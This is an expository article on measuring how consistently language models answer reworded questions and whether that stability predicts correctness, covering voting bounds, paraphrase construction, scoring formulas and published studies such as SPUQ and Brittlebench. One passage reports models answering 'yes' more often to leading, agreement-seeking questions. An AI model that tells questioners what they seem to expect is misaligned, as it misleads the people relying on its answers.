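# Answer stability as a sign of correctness, and predicting a large closed model's errors with a small open one

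## Why a stable answer might be a correct one

Answer stability is how consistently a language model gives the same answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Stable answers tend to be right more often than unstable ones, so instability can be a sign of error. Stability is also easy to measure, since this requires only sending the model text and reading its replies. Some researchers also ask whether unstable answers from a small model that anyone can download and run can predict which questions a large commercial model will get wrong.

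Suppose two models are each asked for the capital of Australia in three ways: "What is the capital of Australia?", "Which city is Australia's capital?" and "In which capital city does Australia's federal parliament sit?" One model replies Canberra all three times, and the other replies Canberra, Sydney, Canberra. Even someone who knows nothing about Australia can tell that the second model made at least one error, because the question has only one right answer. Three matching replies don't prove that the answer is right, since a model could reply Sydney every time. Whether agreement is still evidence of correctness, and how strong that evidence is, depends on how the model goes wrong.

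Models often change their answers when a question is reworded, and average scores can hide this. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models reworded questions from four benchmarks of factual recall and mathematics, with randomness in text generation switched off so that only the wording could change a reply. Average accuracy usually moved by five percentage points or less, but in the worst cases 47% of the questions drew replies with conflicting grades. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, both on the original wordings and on a majority verdict over all the wordings, yet the two verdicts differed on 23% of the questions. Faghih and colleagues attribute such cases to offsetting errors, in which rewording loses some right answers and gains others. Four-option questions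 leave less room for answers to vary. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that on such questions, models on average gave the same answer to the original and all five paraphrases roughly 70–85% of the time.

### Rewording and resampling

A benign perturbation is a change to the input that should leave the correct answer the same, such as a paraphrase, a typo, or a new order for the options of a multiple-choice question. Each perturbed version of a question is called a variant. The change can also be text added before the question. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) add a neutral sentence on the same topic. For example, the model reads that an artist might release an EP in any year of a career before it is asked which EP Rosalía released in 2019. If a paraphrase subtly changes the meaning of the question, a model can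 be right to change its answer, but its stability score still drops.

Resampling is easy to confuse with rewording. The experimenter sends the identical prompt several times and lets random decoding (the step that draws each next word at random according to the model's probabilities) produce different replies. This measures how much the model's answers vary under one wording, not how much the wording matters. If decoding always takes the most likely word, resampling should give perfect agreement on every question, while a paraphrase can still change the reply. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement between repeated runs towards an AI agent's "consistency" and the effect of rephrased instructions towards its "robustness". Most of the theory about agreement comes from resampling, and applying it to rewording takes an extra argument.

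Under either procedure, the modal answer is the one that comes up most often. A stable error is a wrong answer that the model repeats across variants or samples.

The target model is the model whose errors someone wants to predict. It is usually a closed model, which means users can reach it only through the provider's interface and can't see its weights or internal states. An open model is one whose weights anyone can download, so users can inspect its internal values as well as its replies. A surrogate model is one whose behaviour or internal values someone uses to predict the target's errors.

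### Why users want such a signal

People usually find a model's errors by comparing its answers with an answer key, but someone who needs to ask the model a question doesn't have a key to check against.

Engineers have methods that work without an answer key, but most of them need access that users of closed models lack. One obvious method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words, but Wu and colleagues object that these are unavailable for closed models and suit free-form answers badly. Khan and Fu (2024), who study models that answer questions about images, say in *Consistency and Uncertainty* that a method for a closed model cannot use internal representations or assume a particular architecture. It also should not need a large set of paid-for predictions to train an error detector, or a held-out validation set to tune one. Rewording a question a few times and counting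 how often the answers agree meets all of these requirements.

One could also ask the model how sure it is. Wu and colleagues tried this with 16 models on six benchmarks, and the stated confidence was hardly better than guessing, with an average AUROC between 0.49 and 0.54 depending on the benchmark. AUROC, the standard measure for such scores, is the share of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher score. Rabanser and colleagues write it this way, and ties usually count as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

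AUROC measures how well a score ranks answers, but a user has to decide whether to accept each one. In selective prediction, the system answers if the score passes a threshold, and otherwise declines or hands the question to a person. The share of questions it answers is called the coverage. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is any good, raises accuracy. Khan and Fu first tried this with the confidence scores of BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. On questions like those in its training data, declining the least certain 40% (a coverage of 60%) left almost no errors. On adversarial questions, and on questions unlike the training data, the model was still wrong about 40% of the time at a coverage of 50%. So even if a provider exposes a confidence score, it may fail on unfamiliar questions, where a user most wants it.

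### The argument from scattered errors

Most factual questions have one right answer and many wrong ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the example of birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts with the same prompt gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

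A model that has learned a date tends to give the same answer each time it is asked. If it hasn't learned the date, its guesses usually vary widely because nothing in its training favours one particular wrong answer. Agreement among replies is therefore a sign of knowledge, where "knowledge" means only that training left the model with a strong tendency towards the right answer.

The idea goes back to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), who applied it to reasoning in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had models work through problems step by step, sampled 40 solutions to the same prompt, and kept the most common final answer. They hypothesized that correct chains of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more than incorrect chains do. (Xiao and colleagues later called a broader version the "consistency hypothesis".) With Google's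 PaLM-540B, voting raised accuracy on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. This is indirect evidence that wrong answers scatter, because voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. On the multiple-choice questions of ARC-Challenge, the gain was only 3.5 points, though the model started from 85.2% and had less room to improve.

Because wrong answers scatter, the correct answer can be the most common one even when most samples are wrong. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which an answer that appears in 20% of the samples wins because the other 80% all differ from one another. Milder cases occur in real data. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 samples from the very small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. The correct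 answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems. It made up more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems; on the other 25%, it made up half or fewer but still won because the errors were divided among different answers.

The argument gets weaker as the number of possible wrong answers falls. A true/false question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong replies always agree. A model that in effect flips a coin on each of five variants of a question will get all five wrong about 3% of the time and all five right just as often, so its agreement across the variants is no evidence that the answer is correct.

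The number of wrong answers the model tends to give is what matters, and it can be far smaller than the number that exist. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. In ten independent trials the model always answered 2 or 3, so at least five of the ten replies gave the same wrong number.

### When the most frequent answer is the correct one

The condition under which agreement points to the truth has an exact form. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, state it for resampling: a model gives n independent replies to the identical prompt, and the most frequent answer wins. Let Δ be the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the likeliest wrong answer. If Δ is positive, the vote returns the correct answer with probability at least 1 − δ as soon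 as

n ≥ 2 log(1/δ) / Δ²

with the natural logarithm. If Δ is zero or negative, the vote fails with high probability. The condition is therefore that the correct answer must be the model's single most probable answer. It need not be probable in absolute terms.

The number of samples needed depends heavily on the gap. For a 95% chance of a correct vote, the formula gives 24 samples when Δ is 0.5 and 150 when Δ is 0.2. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a related bound that also depends on the number of possible answers, because each additional wrong answer could also win the vote by chance. With k possible answers, the chance that the vote misses the modal answer is at most (k − 1)e^(−nΔ²/2), where Δ is now the modal answer's lead over the runner-up. When Δ is 0.2 and the target is still 95%, this bound gives 150 samples for two possible answers, as before,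 and 205 for four.

These are guarantees against bad cases, and the vote in Bay and Yearick's data had largely settled by about 64 samples. Still, five variants give a user only a rough estimate of which answer is modal. The estimate is firmer when all five agree than when three do, but it is still only an estimate of the mode.

Bay and Yearick prove that the vote converges to the model's most likely answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. When it is wrong, the vote's accuracy on that question falls towards zero as samples accumulate. In their MATH-500 data, at least one of the 256 attempts was correct on 88% of the problems, but the vote was correct on only 45%. On about 43% of the problems, therefore, the model produced the right answer at least once but that answer lost the vote.

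The argument so far concerns repeated replies to one prompt. Applying it to rewording means redefining an answer's probability as how often the answer comes out when a wording is picked at random from a pool of variants. Wu and colleagues define such a distribution by averaging the model's answer probabilities over the variants. The proof in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* assumes only that each answer is a fixed function of an independent random draw, and a model with deterministic decoding that receives randomly drawn wordings meets this condition. The correct answer then has to be the most probable one across wordings, which is a different requirement from being the most probable under the original prompt. The independence assumption may not hold in practice, because five paraphrases from one paraphrasing program may be so similar that they amount to only two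 or three independent ones.

In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) offer a reason why agreement across rewordings might recover the probabilities that a closed model does not reveal. They gave small open models ten rewordings of each multiple-choice question, using deterministic decoding so that the same prompt always produced the same reply. In their mathematical account, rewording a question shifts the network's final internal representation of it in a random direction. The reply changes when the shift is large enough to move the representation across the boundary between the two leading answers.

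Before any nudge, the leading answer is ahead by a margin m. If the nudges, measured across the boundary, follow the standard logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one), then the share of rewordings that keep the leading answer is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The network's last layer uses the same formula to turn m into a probability. For example, a margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and about 88% of the rewordings should return that answer. Yang and colleagues prove this only for two competing answers and report that the nudges in their experiments were often close to logistic.

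If this account is right, a user can estimate the model's probability for its answer, which the provider does not disclose, by counting how often the answer stays the same across rewordings of the question. That probability can be high even when the answer is wrong. A model that gives Sydney a probability of 0.88 as the capital of Australia will answer Sydney in about 88% of the rewordings.

### Three kinds of question

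How well agreement indicates correctness depends on the type of ignorance, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user asks every question in five variants. On 70% of the questions, the model knows the answer, and all five replies agree on it with probability 0.9. On another 20%, it doesn't know the answer and its guesses scatter, so all five replies agree on one wrong answer with probability 0.02. On the last 10%, it has a misconception, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, perhaps because many web pages repeat the mistake. All five replies then agree on the wrong answer with probability 0.9, the same as for the right answer when the model knows it.

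If five independent replies have a 0.9 chance of all agreeing, each one gives the most common answer about 98% of the time. A chance of 0.02 still allows the most common wrong answer to make up about 45% of replies, so the wrong answers in this example are not extremely scattered.

The table also gives figures for an improved model that has learned the answers to half of the questions it used to get wrong. The questions it learned to answer were all in the scattered group.

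| Kind of question | Chance that all five agree | Share of questions, original model | Unanimous, original model | Share of questions, improved model | Unanimous, improved model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.90 | 70% | 63.0% | 85% | 76.5% |
| Unknown, scattered guesses | 0.02 | 20% | 0.4% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Misconception | 0.90 | 10% | 9.0% | 10% | 9.0% |
| All questions | | 100% | 72.4% | 100% | 85.6% |

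The original model is unanimous on 72.4% of the questions and both unanimous and correct on 63%, so a user who accepts only unanimous answers gets 87% accuracy. Accepting every answer would give 70%, if the modal answer is right on every known question and wrong on all the others. Unanimity is therefore a useful filter, and nearly all the unanimous wrong answers are misconceptions. If all the unknown questions had been of the scattered kind, unanimous answers would have been right 99% of the time.

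Stability has become much worse at detecting errors, even though the model's other results look like modest progress. The improved model knows 85% of the answers, and its unanimous answers are right 89% of the time. But misconceptions have risen from a third to two thirds of the questions it does not know, and the share of wrong answers that are unanimous has risen from 31% to 61%. If the score is "unanimous or not", its AUROC drops from 0.79 to 0.65, compared with 0.94 in the imaginary case without misconceptions.

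This can happen even if the improved model is not careless or overconfident. Its training removed ignorance but not false beliefs, and checking stability can only detect ignorance. Measurements are needed to show whether real models improve this unevenly and how often they repeat their errors. But the example gives a reason to distrust a figure from an old or weak model when the target is a strong one, even if the older study was sound.

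### The part of the link that is arithmetic

Stability and accuracy would be associated to some extent even if scattered guesses played no part. A model that answers every variant of a question correctly gives the same answer each time, so a model that is nearly always right must also be nearly always stable.

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, work this out for rewordings of problems with two possible answers. Their measure, P_C, is the chance that a model is either right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases of the same problem. If θ stands for the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, then

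P_C = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²]

where E is the average over problems. The measure is at its lowest when θ is the same for every problem. For a model with overall accuracy A, that minimum is A² + (1 − A)². A model with 80% accuracy cannot score below 0.68, and one with 95% accuracy cannot score below about 0.90, however sensitive to wording it is. At either level the score can go up to 1, which happens when the model gets each problem right in all its wordings or wrong in all of them. Srikanth and colleagues illustrate this with three patterns of replies that share an accuracy of 80% and differ in P_C. A league table that ranks models by stability will therefore partly repeat the league table for accuracy, and a correlation between the two columns is weak evidence that stability can pick out individual errors.

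Rabanser and colleagues, who repeat the identical task instead of rewording it, score an agent's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate on that task. An agent that succeeds in 95% of the runs gets 0.81, and so does an agent that succeeds in 5% of them. When each run is scored as either a success or a failure, high agreement points to success only because models are reliably right more often than they are reliably wrong on most tests. On a test built from misconceptions, high agreement would point to failure.

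A test of whether stability predicts correctness should measure the two on separate replies. If the same five replies supply both the stability score and the accuracy figure, a question with five correct replies automatically lands in the most stable group, and a question with both right and wrong replies cannot. It is better to grade only the reply to the original wording, compute stability from the replies to the other variants, and compare questions within one model. Both measures will still tend to be high on questions that are easy for the model.

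## Making the variants and scoring the answers

To measure answer stability, an experimenter chooses which kinds of changes to make to a question, writes the variants, checks that each is still the same question, and sends each to the model in a fresh conversation. The experimenter then converts the replies to a common form and counts how many agree. A mistake at any step can make the model's answers look less stable than they are, and some mistakes can make them look more stable.

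### Choosing the kinds of change

| Change | What it tests | How it can alter the question by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Whether the answer depends on particular words or on sentence structure | A near-synonym is broader or narrower than the original word, or a qualifier such as "first" disappears |
| Typo | Whether the model can read damaged text | The damage hits a name, a number, a formula or a "not" |
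| Format | Whether the answer depends on spacing, line breaks or punctuation marks around the text | Quotation marks turn a phrase into a title, or extra spaces break a line of code |
| Option order | Whether the model favours a letter or a position | "Both A and C" now points to different options |
| Translation | Whether the answer depends on the language of the question | A word has no exact equivalent, or a name or unit changes |

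Which of these changes disturbs models most depends on what the experimenter measures. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) perturbed the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how much accuracy models lost. The most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average, while random runs of extra spaces lowered it by 6.5. Putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 78.5% to 62.0%.

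*When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* (2026) reports the reverse order. Across ten models, paraphrases and synonym swaps changed the final answer more often than reformatting and reordering did, by an average of 20 percentage points among changes of similar severity. Both results can be right, because the two studies differ in measure and severity. Accuracy can stay the same while answers change if gains and losses cancel, as Faghih and colleagues found. Romanou and colleagues also did not match severity, and their default typo setting gives every word a 50% chance of damage. For answer stability, the count of changed answers is more relevant than accuracy. Formatting still affects that count, since Kang, Baek and colleagues found in *When Format Changes Meaning* that minor format changes altered predictions even in GPT-4o.

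A translated variant brings in a second difference, because the model may simply read one language worse than another. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) describes a way to keep the two apart. The experimenters wrote five paraphrases of each moral dilemma and compared the replies of two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. Two paraphrases of the same dilemma drew the same choice about 81% of the time. Someone who has such a figure for each language can tell whether an answer that differs between English and Khmer also wavers within English. (The dilemmas have no answer key, so this experiment measured stability without correctness.)

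Some rewordings that seem harmless can distort a stability score. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) tested yes/no questions reworded with synonyms, antonyms and phrases that seek agreement. An antonym reverses the correct answer, as in "Is Canberra north of Sydney?" and "Is Canberra south of Sydney?" A program that only checks whether the replies match will count a model as unstable for getting both right. An agreement-seeking phrase, as in "Sydney is the capital, isn't it?", doesn't change the correct answer but suggests which answer the questioner expects. Many of the models the researchers tested said "yes" more often when the question contained such a phrase. If every variant contains one, a model can agree with all of them and get a perfect stability score for a wrong answer.

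### Writing and checking the variants

Experimenters usually have another language model write the paraphrases. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for one rewording each and told them not to change the answer options. He also gave them the correct answer, which helps them keep the meaning but could add a hint to the new wording. He first removed questions shorter than ten words, which would exclude "What is the capital of Australia?", because even a small rewording of a very short question can change its meaning. Filtering this way produces cleaner variants, but the results then describe longer questions than many users ask.

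In *Say It Another Way* (2025), annotators accepted between 33% and 92% of the paraphrases written by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, depending on the type of paraphrase and the model that wrote it. Some of the rejected paraphrases kept the meaning but sounded unnatural, and the annotators did not always agree on which ones did. Romanou and colleagues used a looser test, which a variant passes if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. GPT-5 judged the four kinds of word damage most likely to fail this test and found only five failures in 2,400 cases. These included splitting "greater than" and deleting a small word such as "of" from a statement about quantities.

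An automatic check can use textual entailment. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second, and researchers have trained small models to estimate this. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, required most kinds of perturbed mathematics problem to entail the original, and had a language model confirm that the meaning was unchanged. Entailment in one direction does not guarantee that the answer stays the same. "Ann has five apples and buys three more" entails "Ann has five apples", but if the question is how many apples she has now, the answer is eight for the first and five for the second.

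A person should also read a sample of the variants without knowing how the model answered them. Faulty variants are probably more common among those that changed the answer, but discarding them only from that group artificially raises the stability score.

### Asking the questions and reading the replies

Each variant needs a fresh conversation. If the model can see its earlier reply, it may repeat that reply for consistency, and the test then fails to isolate the effect of wording. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) recommends resetting or carefully managing the context for this reason. The model version, system message and decoding settings should also stay the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that variants should share the same task, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring.

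Normalisation puts equivalent replies into one form, so that "1,000" and "1000" match. When the options are reordered, the program has to convert each letter back into the text of its option, because "B" means something different in each variant. Choi had models put the final answer after a fixed prefix, and Romanou and colleagues had them enclose it in a tag, so that a program could find the answer however much reasoning came before it.

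Rewording a query can make a model abandon the requested format. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) wrote five variants of each of 150 queries and tested five compact models at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word. Some of the queries asked for only a label or a single choice. About 22% of the replies to variants of these queries contained the correct label, and most of the rest were conversational prose. Exact-match scoring would count many of these conversational replies as changed answers, even if the model's conclusion had stayed the same.

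Rewording a prompt may change the format of a reply without changing the answer. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. They wrote three paraphrases of the instructions and left the news items unchanged. With the original instructions, 98.6% of the replies from Qwen2.5-7B contained readable JSON, but with one of the paraphrases only 31.2% did. Maiti and Chowdhury then searched the replies for a category name even where the JSON was broken, and found that the category matched the one chosen under the original instructions in 94% of cases. An experimenter can avoid most of this trouble by rewording only the question and keeping the formatting instructions word for word.

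### Four scores

Suppose a model gives the answers a₁ to a_k to k variants of a question, and a₀ to the original wording. Let n_a be the number of variants that get answer a, and let p_a = n_a/k be that answer's share. Four simple scores are in use.

Agreement with the original answer = (number of variants for which a_i = a₀) / k

Modal share = (largest n_a) / k

Entropy H = −Σ p_a log₂ p_a

Any-change flag = 1 if at least one a_i differs from a₀, and 0 otherwise

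Agreement with the original answer suits a user who has already received a reply and wants to know whether to trust it, while the modal share suits someone who plans to use the majority answer. The two measures can differ widely when the original answer is not the majority answer. For example, if the original wording returned B and seven of eight variants return A, the modal share is 0.88 and agreement with the original is at most 0.13.

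Entropy is zero when all the variants agree and grows as the answers spread out. It also depends on how the minority answers are split. Six A's and two B's have an entropy of 0.81 bits, while six A's, one B and one C have 1.06 bits, though both have a modal share of 0.75. The maximum depends on how many different answers are possible (1 bit for a yes/no question, 3 bits for eight variants that all disagree), so raw entropies from different kinds of question are not comparable. The flag is the easiest score to explain, but it gets stricter with every added variant, because each one is another chance for the answer to change.

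Unreadable replies affect these scores more than one might expect. For example, a model might answer A to the original wording, then answer A to six of the eight variants, B to one, and give a reply that the program can't read to the other.

| Treatment of the unreadable reply | Agreement with original | Modal share | Entropy | Any-change flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 0.59 bits | 1 |
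| Counted as its own answer | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1.06 bits | 1 |
| Read again and found to be A | 7/8 = 0.88 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 0.54 bits | 1 |

The entropy nearly doubles from the first row to the second, although the model's replies are the same. If the single B had been an A, the flag would also depend on whether the unreadable reply was dropped (0) or counted (1).

Dropping unreadable replies is the riskiest option, since a question with seven unreadable replies and one A would get a perfect stability score. A better rule is to reread failed replies with a more tolerant program, count any that are still unreadable as a separate answer, and report how often that happened. A refusal or an "I don't know" is readable and should have its own category. The experimenter should fix the rule before seeing which answers are correct.

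Some published scores with similar names are based on accuracy, not on whether the answers stay the same. Golsefid's "Stability" is accuracy with more weight on the heavily perturbed questions. Choi's score is −log₂ of the average standard deviation of accuracy across three wordings, with accuracy measured over eight option orders. On general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B's score of 2.19 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 3.43 to about 9. A model that gave a different wrong answer to each wording would have zero accuracy every time, so it would count as perfectly consistent under Choi's score. Both scores also require an answer key, so a user without one can't use them to spot likely errors.

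### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

"Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are the same answer, but a program that compares strings counts them as two. The usual remedy is to compare meanings with an entailment model, commonly by grouping two replies if each entails the other. Each group then counts as a single answer in the formulas above. Entropy calculated over these groups is called semantic entropy.

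The input to the entailment model should include the question along with each reply, because "1969" and "the year of the first Moon landing" match only as answers to a question about a date. Two replies can also match a third without matching each other, as "1989" and "1991" may both match "around 1990". The groups then depend on the order in which the program compares the replies.

One can avoid forming groups by averaging over pairs. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) defines the consistency of n answers as

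Cons = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ s(y_i, y_j), over all pairs with i ≠ j

where s is a measure of similarity, such as the probability that one answer entails the other. If s is 1 for matching answers and 0 for all others, this is the share of pairs that agree. In the eight-variant example, 15 of the 28 pairs agree when the unreadable reply counts as its own answer, which gives 0.54. Pairwise agreement is always at or below the modal share, so the two need separate scales.

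Automatic comparison of meanings can go wrong, so it is worth checking against human judgment. For *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022), three volunteers labelled 903 pairs of answers to paraphrased questions as equivalent or not, and the researchers compared these labels with their automatic scores. An experimenter could run the same check on a few hundred pairs of answers to their own questions.

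### Separating wording from random decoding

A model may answer eight variants of a question differently because the wording changed, or because its answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. To tell these causes apart, the experimenter sends every variant several times. For example, two questions might each have four wordings, with the model answering each wording five times.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Variance due to wording | Variance due to random decoding |
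|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies of A, question X | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Replies of A, question Y | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Both questions get A in 16 of 20 replies, so a score that pools all the replies can't tell them apart. The wording makes no difference to question X, while on question Y three quarters of the variation comes from it. The calculation treats each reply as 1 if it is A and 0 if not. If p_j is the share of A under wording j and p is the overall share, then

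p(1 − p) = Var(p_j) + average of p_j(1 − p_j)

The left side is the total variance. On the right, the first term is the variance due to wording, and the second is the variance due to random decoding. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same rule, the law of total variance, to separate the noise in repeated answers from the noise of sampling only some of the possible questions.

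Real data need a correction because a few replies give only a rough estimate of each p_j. Even if the true share of A were 0.8 under every wording, the observed shares would differ by chance, with an expected variance of 0.16/R for R replies per wording. That is 0.032 with five replies. With one reply per wording, it is 0.16, the total variance, and the data can't separate the effect of wording from chance.

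Maiti and Chowdhury used a crossed design of this kind, with four wordings of the instructions and three runs of each, at a low temperature of 0.2. Mistral-7B chose the same category in all three runs of the original instructions on 95.2% of the news items. Its choices under the reworded instructions matched those under the original on 91–93% of items. Three replies are less likely to all agree than two, so the true effect of wording is at least the gap of two to four points between these figures. The same comparison is misleading for Llama-3-8B. Its three runs agreed on 87.8% of items, while one paraphrase matched the original on 93.9%, which would suggest that rewording made the model more consistent. A fair comparison needs the same number of replies on both sides and the same rule for reading them.

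### SPUQ and Brittlebench

SPUQ (sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification) deliberately combines the two sources in one score. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, perturb the prompt, raise or vary the temperature, and collect one reply to each perturbed prompt. They then compare these replies with the reply y₀ to the original:

c = Σ w_i s(y₀, y_i) / Σ w_i

Here s is the textual similarity of two replies, and w_i is the similarity of variant i to the original prompt, so a paraphrase further from the original counts for less. With exact matching and equal weights, c is the fraction of variants that get the original answer. In one example, GPT-3 was asked whether Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar, and it wrongly answered "no" with 92% probability. Repeating the question would mostly have produced the same wrong answer, but two of four paraphrases got a "yes",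 which lowered the confidence score to 0.5.

Gao and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and judged the scores by their expected calibration error. This is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over bins of answers with similar confidence. SPUQ cut this error by about half on average relative to other methods, including resampling. On a summarization task, GPT-3's error was 0.39 with resampling and 0.21 with SPUQ.

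Both rewording and raising the temperature contributed to the improvement. A lower calibration error does not guarantee a better ranking of right and wrong answers, because lowering every score of an overconfident model can reduce the error without changing the order. However, Gao and colleagues report that SPUQ's scores also correlated best with accuracy in most of their tests. They chose its settings using 30 questions with known answers, so the method needs a small answer key.

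Their explanation is too simple. They say that resampling captures "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from the variability of language, and that perturbation captures "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. But resampling can also capture uncertainty from missing knowledge, which led DeepSeek-V3 to give three different birthdays for Kalai in reply to one unchanged prompt. Since SPUQ takes one reply per variant, we can't tell from its data how much each source contributed.

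Brittlebench addresses a different question: how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording, and how much from some questions being harder than others. Romanou and colleagues grade every reply as right (1) or wrong (0) and split the variance of the grades:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance across questions of each question's average grade over all its variants. V_prompt is the average variance of the grades within a question. The "brittleness" score is V_prompt divided by the total variance, V_item + V_prompt. If a model always gets one question right, always gets a second wrong and gets a third right in half its variants, the total variance is 0.25, V_prompt is 0.083, and brittleness is one third.

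Brittleness was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so random decoding may account for part of V_prompt, which they describe as an upper bound on the effect of wording. Brittleness can also be high when few answers change. A model that got every question right in 95% of its variants would have a brittleness of 100%, because no question would be harder than any other. The grades record only right or wrong, so a switch from one wrong answer to another does not affect the score. Brittleness describes a model or a benchmark, so a user who doubts a particular reply still needs one of the four scores above.

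### How many variants, at what temperature, and at what cost

The benefit of extra variants shrinks quickly. Gao and colleagues found that the correlation between SPUQ's score and accuracy levelled off at about five perturbed prompts. That is an average over many questions, and the score for any one question is still rough. If the true share of A is 0.75, the modal share from eight independent variants has a standard error of about 0.15, and halving that takes 32 variants. Five variants also allow only a few possible scores, so many questions tie, which limits the choice of cut-off for accepting answers.

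With a fixed number of calls, more wordings are usually better than more repeats. If wording contributes a variance of σ_w² and random decoding σ_r², the estimated share of A from K wordings with R replies each has a variance of

σ_w²/K + σ_r²/(KR)

For question Y, eight wordings with one reply each give 0.020, and four wordings with two replies each give 0.035. Repeats are useful only for learning how much of the variation is random, and an experimenter can measure that on a subset of the questions. For 1,000 questions, a full design with eight variants and five replies to each takes 40,000 calls. Collecting one reply per variant, plus four more replies per variant on 100 of the questions, takes 11,200.

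The right temperature depends on the purpose. At a temperature near zero, almost all the variation in answers comes from the prompt's wording, although commercial interfaces may still return slightly different replies to the same prompt. A higher temperature adds random variation, which helped SPUQ's calibration but makes the cause of a changed answer harder to identify. Someone who wants to know how reliable a deployed system is should use that system's own temperature.

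Paraphrases are often cheap to write. Gao and colleagues get all of theirs from one request to ChatGPT, and Khan and Fu use a small model for their rephrasings. The main expense is having the target model answer the original question and every variant. These calls can run in parallel, so the user need not wait much longer, but with five variants the user pays for six answers instead of one.

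## How well stability predicts correctness

In most published tests, answer stability separates right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with AUROCs between about 0.6 and 0.8. How much a user would gain by paying for six calls instead of one depends on whether the provider already shows a confidence score and on how widely the user's questions vary in difficulty.

### An early test on questions about images

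Khan and Fu, who found that BLIP's confidence scores failed on unfamiliar and adversarial questions, tried stability as an alternative. Their method needs a second, smaller model that they trained to write questions about images. It has four steps:

1. The target model answers the original question about an image.
2. The question generator receives the image and that answer, but not the original question, and writes a new question that the answer should fit.
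3. The target model answers the new question about the same image.
4. After up to five such rounds, the score is the share of new questions that drew the original answer.

Each target model always picked its highest-scoring answer from a fixed list, so a changed answer came from the changed question, not from random decoding. The generator had under 700 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Of the three target models, BLIP and ALBEF had about 200 million each, and BLIP-2 used a language model with 11 billion.

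Khan and Fu tested the method on three sets of questions. VQAv2 resembles the models' training data, OK-VQA needs knowledge from outside the image, and people wrote the questions in AdVQA to defeat image models. Their tables imply these error rates for BLIP:

| Questions | Wrong, all answers | Wrong, answers that survived all five rephrasings |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (ordinary) | 16% | 8–9% |
| OK-VQA (unfamiliar) | 52% | 40–45% |
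| AdVQA (adversarial) | 57% | 50–55% |

On ordinary questions, perfect stability cut the error rate almost in half. On adversarial questions it made little difference, and more than half of the perfectly stable answers were wrong.

BLIP's own confidence was a better filter than stability on the unfamiliar questions. About 40% of the OK-VQA answers stayed the same across all five rephrasings, and at least 40% of those were wrong. Of the 40% of answers in which BLIP was most confident, 30% were wrong. Stability is therefore mainly useful to people who can't see a confidence score.

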